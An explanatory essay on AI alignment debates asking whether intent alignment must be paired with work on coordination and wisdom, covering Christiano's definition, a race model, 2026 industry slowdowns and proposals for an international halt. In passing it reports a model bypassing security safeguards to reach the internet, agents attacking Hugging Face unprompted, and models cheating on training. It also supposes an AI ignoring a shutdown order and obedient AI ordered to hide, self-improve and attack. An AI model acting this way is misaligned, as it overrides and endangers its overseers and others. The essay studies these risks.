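# Whether research on intent alignment must be paired with work on coordination and wisdom

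## What intent alignment covers and what it leaves out

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants, whether or not it succeeds. The principal is the person or group whose wishes the system acts on, also sometimes called the "operator", "overseer" or "user". Intent alignment matters most to researchers who expect machines to do nearly all of the world's intellectual work, because people would then have little ability to correct systems that were trying to do something else. Many of these researchers consider it the first technical problem to solve. Others argue that obedient AI can still lead to bad outcomes when its principals are rivals or haven't worked out what they should want. They conclude that alignment research must be paired with research on coordination and wisdom.

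Much of the argument comes from four people. Paul Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI and then moved to the Alignment Research Center, according to Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP in 2021. Rohin Shah wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of the field, and surveyed the field's literature in a talk, *What's been happening in AI alignment*. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who proposed b-money, a forerunner of Bitcoin, writes about unsolved problems in philosophy and the trouble they may cause once AI is powerful. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argues that humanity's safety involves many people and many AI systems at once, so a theory of one machine serving one principal omits much of the danger.

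### Trying to do what someone wants

The definition comes from Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which explains it with the example of a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. This assistant is aligned, because alignment in this sense depends only on motive. More knowledge or skill would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned.

Suppose an AI goes to buy apples because it believes its principal likes them, but the principal prefers oranges. Christiano counts this AI as aligned. Philosophers distinguish two readings of a sentence such as "the AI is trying to do what its principal wants". On the *de re* reading, there is a particular thing the principal wants, here oranges, and the AI is trying to get that thing. On the *de dicto* reading, the AI's aim is "whatever my principal wants", and it acts on its best guess about what that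 is. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, the only one of the two that is true of the apple buyer.

On the *de dicto* reading, an aligned AI aims at whatever its principal wants, so it has a reason to find out what that is. It should decide whether to ask about the fruit by weighing how much the choice matters to the principal, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be. It can also misjudge whether to ask, staying quiet when it should have interrupted, and still be aligned.

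Christiano lists errors that an aligned assistant can still make. It can misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect because it does not know enough about the world, or foresee the side effect without knowing that the principal would mind. It can make moral and psychological mistakes. It can also build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, so intent alignment in one generation of machines does not guarantee it in the next. A principal can usually notice and correct a bad purchase, but a powerful successor with its own aims may not allow correction.

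A related term is *corrigible*, which describes an AI that accepts correction and shutdown and leaves its principal in control. Most principals want to stay in control, so an AI that is trying to do what they want will ordinarily be corrigible too. But an intent-aligned AI could sincerely believe that ignoring an order to stop would serve its principal better, by the principal's own standards. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, took this as a sign that intent alignment is too weak a condition by itself, since its defenders appeal to corrigibility when someone describes a well-meaning AI causing a catastrophe.

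Christiano calls his own definition extremely imprecise, mainly because of the words "trying" and "wants". An AI may not be trying to achieve the objective that its training rewarded, just as human beings do not try to maximise reproductive fitness even though evolution selected them for it. He considers "wants" even harder to define. It could mean what the principal would say they want today, or what they would want after learning and thinking a great deal more. If moral realism is true, so that there are facts about value independent of anyone's opinion, one might also care about what is good in that sense.

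In the discussion beneath the post, Christiano told Dai that he meant the idealised sense, not the narrow one. Dai's test case was a user who asks for help finding their true values by a method that would in fact lock in the wrong ones. Christiano answered that a helper who overlooks a consideration that would have changed the user's whole view has made a mistake, in the ordinary English sense. Idealising the principal's wants improves the target, but on the *de dicto* reading an AI that aims at the target and misses is still aligned, so the ability to hit it still falls outside the definition.

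### Motivation and competence

In a comment on Christiano's post, Shah read him as proposing a new way of dividing the problem of getting AI to do what people want. The older way, which Shah called definition and optimisation, was first to define the desired behaviour exactly, for instance as a utility function (a rule that scores every outcome), and then to build a machine that optimises it. Christiano's way, as Shah read it, was first to get the AI to try to do what people want, and then to make it competent enough to succeed. Shah called these parts motivation and competence.

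Shah preferred the second way of dividing the problem for several reasons, mainly that it puts the urgent difficulty into one half. An AI that is trying to help may blunder, but Shah thought it much less likely to cause human extinction, though he acknowledged an exception if it built an unaligned successor. In a conversation with Filan, Christiano explained why bad motives look so much worse. He asked listeners to imagine ten bad employees for every living person, some of them running the armed forces. By the time people noticed, they would have nobody comparably efficient to hand the work to, and the systems could prevent them from taking it back.

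Shah's next reason was that people already provide examples of good motivation. Anyone can picture a person who sincerely wants to help, but nobody knows how to derive the ideal behaviour for a given set of goals, let alone carry it out. He also expected failures to be less severe. A strong optimiser working from a slightly wrong definition pushes hardest on exactly the points where the definition is wrong, while a slightly clumsy helper makes only slight mistakes. The optimiser's failure is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people or machines aim at it. Shah added that the new way of dividing the problem leaves room for people to go on interacting with the AI, and that years of work on the old one had produced many negative results and few positive ones. As drawbacks, he listed its informality, the small amount of research done within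 it so far, and the belief of many colleagues that any sufficiently intelligent system will behave like a utility maximiser anyway, in which case the old problems return.

Dai offered a case that is hard to classify as a failure of intent or of competence. A perfect imitation of a person who wants to help puts questions to an oracle, a superintelligent question-answering machine, and carelessly asks one that sets the oracle to work on harmful ends. Shah first called this a failure of competence, because the imitation neither wanted nor foresaw the result. Dai replied that once the oracle starts this work, the system as a whole is no longer trying to do what the principal wants. Shah then agreed that the distinction does not suit compound systems. Christiano thought it did, and judged the compound system unaligned in situations where the imitation would ask such a question. If Christiano is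 right, alignment is a property of a system together with its circumstances, and researchers who find out in advance which questions are safe are arguably doing alignment work.

Kosoy raised a similar difficulty about inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine infers someone's goals from their behaviour. If the method rests on false assumptions about human behaviour, the machine may infer goals unrelated to the person's own. One can describe such a machine as trying to help but mistaken about how, or as pursuing alien goals. She saw nothing in the algorithm that settles which description is right.

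The distinction is still useful despite these two cases, and most examples fall clearly on one side of it. But the claim that the urgent danger lies in motivation depends on catastrophes starting from bad motives, and in Dai's oracle example the catastrophe starts from ignorance in a well-meaning part of the system.

The field includes more than motivation and competence. In *AI alignment landscape*, a talk at the EA Global conference, Christiano (2019) divided "making AI go well" into three main parts: making AI aligned, making it competent, and coping with its impacts. Most of what Dai and Critch worry about belongs to the third part.

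### The dispute over the word

Before Christiano's post, "alignment" had a wider meaning in some of the same circles. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AI alignment* (2015), an entry for the reference site Arbital, defined it as the study of how to develop advanced machine intelligence "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Yudkowsky belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. The term draws on the image of a rocket, which has to be pointed in a direction after it is built. The Arbital entry rejects any division between building an advanced AI and getting good outcomes from it. LessWrong's wiki keeps the wide definition in an entry that Yudkowsky and others last edited in February 2025.

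The two definitions differ when a principal with a mistaken idea of what is worth wanting orders something harmful, and the AI carries out the order in a sincere attempt to do what the principal wants. If the order is also consistent with the principal's considered wishes, the AI is aligned under Christiano's definition but not under the wide one, because running it produced a bad outcome.

Dai objected to the narrow meaning on practical grounds. Christiano had written that the wider definition includes many subproblems that are "much less urgent" and probably need quite different techniques. Dai disagreed about the urgency. The narrow definition excludes helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs, and he considered both crucial. He also feared that well-motivated AI might itself corrupt its users' values. Excluding such problems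 from "alignment" lowers their priority without any argument that they matter less. It also misleads people. Someone who hears that alignment is the most urgent problem may take the word in the wide sense, and newcomers who might have worked on the excluded problems may never look at them.

Christiano conceded that people should not use a definition to imply that some research deserves more or less priority, and that he should not have written the sentence about urgency. He did not think alignment was obviously a higher priority than the other problems, and he wanted to name them separately so that people could compare them. Later in the same exchange he took back part of this concession, and the sentence is still in the post. He decided that it expressed what he meant after all, because "alignment" in the narrow sense refers to one high-priority problem and is not meant to include every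 such problem.

Christiano's case against the wide definition is strong as an argument about terminology. If alignment means whatever leads AI to produce good outcomes, then improving an AI's predictions counts as alignment, and so does work on AI ethics or on sharing the gains fairly, provided that it helps. Nearly every researcher could claim to work on alignment. He proposed "beneficial AI" for the wide idea, and Dai said that on the merits he preferred this too, if everyone could agree to switch, but not everyone did. By 2021 Christiano was saying "intent alignment" when he wanted to be exact, and in 2023 Dai still held that plain "alignment" should go back to its older and wider meaning. The term "intent alignment" avoids the ambiguity, and people can use it without taking a view on which problems come first.

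### Coordination, wisdom and reflection

Coordination is the ability of rival people, firms or states to reach and keep agreements that leave all of them better off. Intent alignment does not provide this ability. If two rivals each get a perfectly loyal AI assistant, both become more capable, but their conflict remains unresolved. Dai gave the example of an AI aligned with Alice, who sees a benefit in manipulating Bob. The AI's loyalty to Alice does not protect Bob. When coordination fails, the parties can end up in a race, each giving up safety or careful thought to avoid falling behind.

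Wisdom here means the ability of people and institutions to work out what they should want and to recognize which steps they cannot undo. It depends on reflection, in which people examine and revise their values. Reflection requires time and some safety from pressure. Wisdom also includes philosophical competence, the ability to reach correct, or at least not disastrous, conclusions on questions that no experiment can settle. The opposite is value corruption, a change in people's values that they would reject if they understood how it happened. Christiano calls much the same thing "value drift." He objected to Dai that people take "corruption" to imply a wish to keep values fixed. Dai agreed but thought "drift" had a similar drawback. Neither wants values to stay fixed. Reflection also changes values, and it is difficult to tell which changes people would endorse.

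### Three claims in one

The statement that research on intent alignment "must be paired" with work on coordination and wisdom runs together three claims that need different evidence.

Christiano agrees with his critics that solving intent alignment would not by itself secure a good outcome. He told Filan that he thinks of intent misalignment as perhaps half of the total risk in the early transition from human to machine thinking. In the other half, humanity survives but does something it might have considered a mistake if events had gone differently. For instance, AI may produce more persuasive rhetoric than people have ever had to withstand, and so distort how a society decides what it wants. Both this and misalignment frighten him because there are few second chances. A society that has gone down a bad path is by then content with where it is, and there is nobody outside it to tell it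 to try again. He named Dai as the person who keeps others from forgetting such risks.

The timing claim is that people must have coordination and wisdom by the time powerful aligned AI arrives, and cannot leave the AI to supply them. Someone can accept the sufficiency claim without accepting this one, because a problem may be grave and still be one that later people, helped by capable, aligned AI, are better placed to solve. Christiano leans towards this view. He told Filan that many of the dangers of a fast-moving future belong to the civilisation that people and AI will become, and are in some sense not for the present generation to deal with. He wrote to Dai that working out how to deliberate well could wait until people actually sit down to deliberate. But he does not reject the timing claim entirely. He allowed that helping people avoid errors in deliberation may be more urgent, and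 he told Filan that some risks will arrive before AI is competent enough to help much with them, so a lot of the work falls to people now.

The allocation claim is that, at the present margin, more research effort should move from intent alignment to coordination and wisdom. It concerns the next researcher or grant, so it depends on how large each danger is, how many people already work on each problem, and how much one more could achieve. Someone could accept the timing claim but reject this one because they think nobody knows how to do useful research on wisdom. In 2018 Christiano judged work on alignment several times more valuable than work on the evolution of values, though he said he would gladly see the latter funded. He thus accepted the first claim, mostly rejected the second, and rejected the third as a guide to his own work.

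The following sections test the three claims separately. The allocation claim can hold even if the sufficiency claim is false. Commenting on Christiano's map in *AI alignment landscape*, Shah observed that better coordination often helps society cope with the impacts of AI and helps developers pay the "alignment tax", the extra cost of building an aligned system when a cheaper one is available. If competing developers will not pay that tax, coordination is needed to get aligned AI built in the first place.

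## Coordination as a condition for solving alignment at all

Developers who will not accept the alignment tax for fear of losing to a rival need an agreement before anyone has aligned a powerful system. That is well before the rivalries between owners of obedient AI that worry Dai and Critch. Aligned AI could not help them reach this agreement, because they would need the agreement to build aligned AI. So if developers are in this position, the timing claim holds for coordination, whether or not it also holds for wisdom.

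### The alignment tax

The alignment tax includes the staff and computing power that a company devotes to safety instead of capability, the months of testing, and any loss of usefulness in the product. In a race, delay usually matters most. Almost any developer will build the aligned version if it takes an extra week, but if it takes an extra year, a developer with a three-month lead would lose that lead by building it.

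A developer with no rivals would have good reason to accept even a large alignment tax, since it would suffer from a catastrophe along with everyone else. A developer with rivals can't ensure that nobody builds the unaligned version just by waiting. It may lose its customers and influence, and a less careful company may build the dangerous system anyway. Every company can reason this way, even if all of them would prefer that everyone waited.

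Alignment research reduces the alignment tax, which is the extra time, money or performance a developer gives up to make a system aligned. If developers coordinate, they can all accept the remaining tax together, so that none of them falls behind the others. How much coordination alignment requires therefore depends on how large the tax still is after the technical work, compared with the leads that developers hold over their competitors. Nobody knows how large the tax will be for systems much more capable than people.

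### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this reasoning into a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so each unit of safety sets a team back by one unit of capability. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

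Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety depends only on enmity (*e*) and the capability gap between the top two teams (*Δ*). The leader chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, or 1 if *Δ*/*e* exceeds 1. This follows from the second team's options. To overtake a leader whose safety level is *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore gains nothing by overtaking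 as long as *s* − *Δ* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.

Suppose there are two teams, the gap between them is 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to catch up, which would give it a payoff of 0.2. Letting the leader win would also give it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it gains nothing by competing harder. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can take full precautions.

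This formula applies only when capabilities are public. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, which is *µ*/(*en*), again capped at 1. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds a risk of *ε* in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). When each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), also capped at 1.

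The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from the formulas when *µ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams make disaster more likely in every column here. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, when *µ* is large and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. They were more surprised to find that disaster is least likely when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners.

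The value of *µ* connects the model to the alignment tax. Full precautions always reduce a team's progress by one unit, so when *µ* is large that loss is small next to the differences in skill between teams. Risk falls as *µ* rises, and near *µ* = 0 the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about this ratio beyond favouring technical approaches that offer little reward for risk-taking. Alignment researchers who reduce the alignment tax are trying to do much the same thing. The model therefore supports technical work as well as coordination. For coordination, Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries, merging teams, and agreeing to move away from the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous.

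The model is heavily simplified, with one finishing line, one winner, and a single choice of safety level for each team. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that it could be extended to include differing levels of enmity between teams, uncertainty about rivals' safety, and choices that unfold over time. It also has no regulator and no small accident that frightens everyone before a large one. Safety brings no commercial benefit in the model, though real customers may avoid a product that misbehaves. All the teams agree on how dangerous a given level of precaution is, whereas real developers disagree, and the most optimistic may see no reason to slow down. The percentages are therefore not forecasts. The relationship between a developer's lead and how cautious it can be without losing is more general and easier to compare with what companies do.

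### Slowing down without a binding agreement

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing more capable models, once included a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the model predicts, since the company's caution now depends on the size of its lead.

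In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools for everyone to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, so that people would have the option of taking more time.

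In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. He also called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and for governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states.

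The four biggest AI companies responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Endorsements are easy to make, but two of the companies also delayed their own work. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). OpenAI later said that the pause came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

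On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough by January. Under a new experimental rule, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on improving later models' capabilities. Dozens of engineers moved from capability work to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

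These delays are evidence against the simplest version of the coordination argument, in which no competitor slows down unless a treaty or law forces it to. Anthropic's delay is the stronger evidence, because OpenAI was responding to a failure it had to fix anyway. Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose by more than 10% that day, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, though they were also recovering from a fall the week before.

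However, both companies slowed only by amounts that left them competitive. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he acknowledged that smaller-scale research had continued inside Anthropic. The delay did not stop the rest of the field. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece hostile to Amodei's proposals, listed four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Google may have trained those models well before Anthropic's delay, so the releases do not prove that it took advantage. No company in 2026 tested whether it would give up its whole lead for safety, as a large alignment tax would require.

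Amodei gives another reply to the race model in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Other companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks people underestimate it. If good practice attracts staff and customers, those benefits offset part of the alignment tax, and developers will accept that part without any agreement. This works best for practices that outsiders can see and that cost less than the recruits are worth. It gives a company much less reason to accept a year's delay.

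Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to the top also induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence. He considers the safety standard at Anthropic's "top" badly inadequate. He praised companies for letting in outside evaluators, but wrote that they had only partly kept their promise about them. The companies gave evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect intellectual property, so competition limited even a pledge they had made willingly.

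The agreements between companies have no means of enforcement. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed limits on how far AI's capabilities may exceed people's. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* pointed out that their essay does not name anyone to verify compliance or specify any consequence for breaking the rules. OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist has admitted that this measure is hard to compare between companies.

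OpenAI also promised to publish its own perplexity figures. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, publishing capabilities can make a race more dangerous because the leader learns how close its rivals are. But an agreement cannot be monitored without some such measurement, and Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Evidence about rivals' precautions would be more reassuring than evidence about their progress. The outside evaluators could document those precautions if companies gave them full access.

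Antitrust law is a further obstacle to private agreements. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern within the companies that working together on safety would draw attention from competition regulators. Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" without government support, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to a longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. OpenAI's charter offers a partial way around the problem by committing the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. That would reduce the number of leading teams, as Armstrong and colleagues recommended, but it depends on OpenAI accepting that another project is ahead and deserves trust.

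Amodei now says that only law can secure wide compliance. He wants Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, and to let regulators block training or deployment that poses an unacceptable risk. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his reason is that a single company outside the rules could endanger the public. One would expect this position from a developer in a race that it cannot leave on its own.

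An established company that wants to burden its competitors might also call for regulation. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Others noted that slower development would spare the companies some of the rising cost of new models. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of capture, because capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, while the argument over AI is loud and the public is wary of the industry. The companies' motives may well be mixed, so their stated wish for regulation is weaker evidence about the race than the delays themselves and their limits.

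Governments have agreed on less than the companies have. In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on "super intelligence". It would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in China that month, they agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The US Treasury secretary disclosed the agreement afterwards, and it is not in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

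### An international halt

Some researchers consider even a legally enforced slowdown far too weak. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2026) proposed that states halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks until someone can build it safely. They think the halt might have to last for decades. Developers still cannot reliably prevent users from tricking models into producing forbidden material, or models from cheating on their training tasks. Scher and colleagues infer that developers are not on course to solve the harder problems of superintelligence, where people may be unable to recover from a failure. They also argue that no other industry would accept even a 10% chance of human extinction.

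They estimate that partial coordination gains little time. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China made an agreement that nobody enforced elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want those two countries to lead a coalition that brings in nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, imposing sanctions.

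The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could go on using existing models. The coalition would track down the world's AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would check how owners used their chips.

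Limits on computing power would not be enough, because better algorithms achieve the same results with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would match today's run of 10²⁴, and it would need no approval. So they would also prohibit research that advances general AI capabilities, and verify the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The coalition might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had several years of success and broadly agreed on methods, and once states had strong controls on misuse.

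The paper concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and the events of 2026 support this. It proposes starting with transparency measures and building up in stages, as earlier arms control agreements did. The White House accord and the US–China dialogue could serve as early stages, but so far neither limits how fast any developer may proceed.

Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic has described a future in which Chinese companies overtake American ones and the best models make large-scale automated repression possible. That scenario assumes that loopholes in controls on access to American computing power stay open, and it would apply under a halt agreement only if China could evade it. Its ability to do so depends on verification, and Scher and colleagues admit that they cannot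 predict how well their measures would detect a covert state project. New methods that need little computing power would weaken the agreement further. In *America First*, mtslive questions whether slowing down requires China's cooperation, arguing that only the United States can produce a frontier model. American action alone might be enough for a slowdown of months, but not for the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

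A halt would also give governments new powers over chips and researchers, which they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a successful private project could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. The agreement they propose would start with an executive council of two members, the United States and China. The Toda Peace Institute, responding to an earlier proposal by Amodei for cooperation among democracies, argued that the authority to restrict dangerous systems should belong to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any single coalition. A wider body would be fairer to states that share the risk but have no frontier developers. It would also act more slowly, which is why Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers.

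The objection most relevant to alignment is that a halt might deprive researchers of the models they need to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He sees today's models as a rich source of evidence and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Researchers could still study those models under the proposed agreement, but could not build the more capable ones in which new kinds of failure might first appear. Others hope AI will soon do alignment research itself, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems would have to be either aligned already or controllable despite being misaligned, and they would not risk human survival on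 either.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. Such a pause would remove the worry that authoritarian states will develop powerful AI first. Amodei's remaining reasons against pausing are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, which is a judgement about the size of the alignment tax. If the tax is a year or two of extra work, a coordinated slowdown of the kind Amodei proposes could be enough. If it is decades, as MIRI fears, neither the leads that companies hold nor any agreement they have reached so far would provide nearly enough time.

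## Rivals whose AI systems obey them

Suppose the alignment tax is small, or developers agree to accept it, and every powerful AI system tries to do what its principal wants. No principal then needs to fear its own AI. But the principals want different things, and each has a far more capable assistant than any ruler or company has had before. The sufficiency claim, that solving intent alignment would not by itself secure a good outcome, depends largely on what these principals do next.

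### The Corrigible Contender

In 2019 Dai observed that researchers who all said they wanted safe and efficient AI often had different futures in mind. He collected five "success stories", each describing how some line of safety research could contribute to a good outcome.

In the Sovereign Singleton story, an autonomous superintelligent AI takes over the world and optimises it to fit some specification of human values. A Pivotal Tool performs one limited but decisive task, such as disabling hostile AI projects, and then waits for instructions. A Corrigible Contender acts on its principal's short-term preferences and competes for resources and influence with other AI systems, some loyal to other people and some perhaps to nobody. An Interim Quality-of-Life Improver is a deliberately limited AI that cures diseases and solves practical problems while world powers hold back anything stronger,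 which gives safety researchers more time. A Research Assistant helps a leading project extend its lead until the project can attempt one of the other stories.

Dai compared the five in a table, using his own subjective ratings.

| Story | Autonomy | Difficulty of the safety problems | Reliance on human safety | Capability lead needed over other AI | Can trade capability for safety | Assumes strong global coordination | Only a few people have access |
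|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigible Contender | Medium | High | High | None | No | No | No |
| Pivotal Tool | Low | Medium | High | High | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sovereign Singleton | High | Very high | Low | High | Yes | No | Yes |
| Research Assistant | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Some | No | Yes |
| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Low | Low | Medium | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Corrigible Contender is the closest of the five to a world in which researchers solve intent alignment and nothing else changes. It needs neither a lead over other systems nor a global agreement, so it may look like the least demanding route. But in the other stories a lead or an agreement is what protects the AI from competition. A Pivotal Tool starts so far ahead that it can afford to be slower than it might be. An Interim Quality-of-Life Improver does not have to be the best system possible, because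 world powers have agreed not to build anything better. (Shah, whom Dai credited with this story, thought it might need less coordination if the limited AI turned out to be competitive anyway.)

The Contender has no such protection. If it stops to consult its principal and a rival's AI does not, the rival gains. The alignment tax therefore still matters after researchers have learned to build aligned AI, because a principal who continues to accept it loses influence to those who don't.

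Dai also rated the Contender's reliance on human safety as high, and his readers disagreed about what that meant. One asked whether it referred to people's philosophical competence or to the absence of bad actors. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, found the column confusing but thought the Pivotal Tool should score low on it. He imagined competent, careful people asking the tool for the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects with as little disruption as possible, and so preventing most of the trouble. Another commenter replied that people using an AI that waits for instructions face temptation for as long as they have it, whereas with a sovereign AI people face it mainly while building the system. On this view, careful users make failure less likely, but the outcome depends on them just as much.

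In the reply, reliance is distinct from risk. A climber on a single rope relies on it completely, even if the rope is so strong that the risk is low. For the Contender, both reliance and risk are high. Its principals keep deciding what it should do, and because access is open, a good outcome depends on the decisions of everyone who has such an AI.

One commenter suggested lowering the Contender's rating to medium because the AI would act on what its principals would want after reflection, not simply on what they ask for. Acting this way would protect principals from some of their own mistakes, but it would not protect anyone from a principal who still wanted to dominate other people after reflection.

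### Herd's argument

Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, described a world much like the Contender's and argued that it would probably end in disaster. Herd works on alignment and expects it to succeed, at least for AI that follows the orders of particular people. His argument has four steps:

1. The first powerful AI that anyone aligns will take orders from the people who control it.
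2. Those people will not use it to stop others from building such AI.
3. The AI therefore spreads to more and more holders, and it soon becomes able to improve itself.
4. Eventually a holder orders it to hide, improve itself and attack. Whoever attacks first probably wins, and the result may be extinction or a permanent dystopia.

Herd expects the first systems to follow orders, partly because people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to those of humanity as a whole. He also thinks AI that follows instructions is easier to build than AI that pursues good ends on its own, since people can correct its mistakes as they go. The best objection is that orders can be very broad. A coalition could tell its AI to do the right thing, or to serve the combined goals of humanity, and invite others to join. But if the people in control have the motives Herd describes, being able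 to give such an order gives them no new reason to give up control. Building AI with good values of its own may not avoid the problem either, since, as another commenter pointed out, anyone with an open copy of such a model can cheaply retrain it to obey.

A "pivotal act" is researchers' term for an action that decisively changes the situation, such as preventing everyone else from building powerful AI. Herd doubts that the first people to control powerful AI would attempt one. He expects AI to improve fairly gradually, so the first system would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking them and then monitor the world for new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war. Company leaders may lack the nerve for it. Governments are bolder but more likely to provoke a nuclear response.

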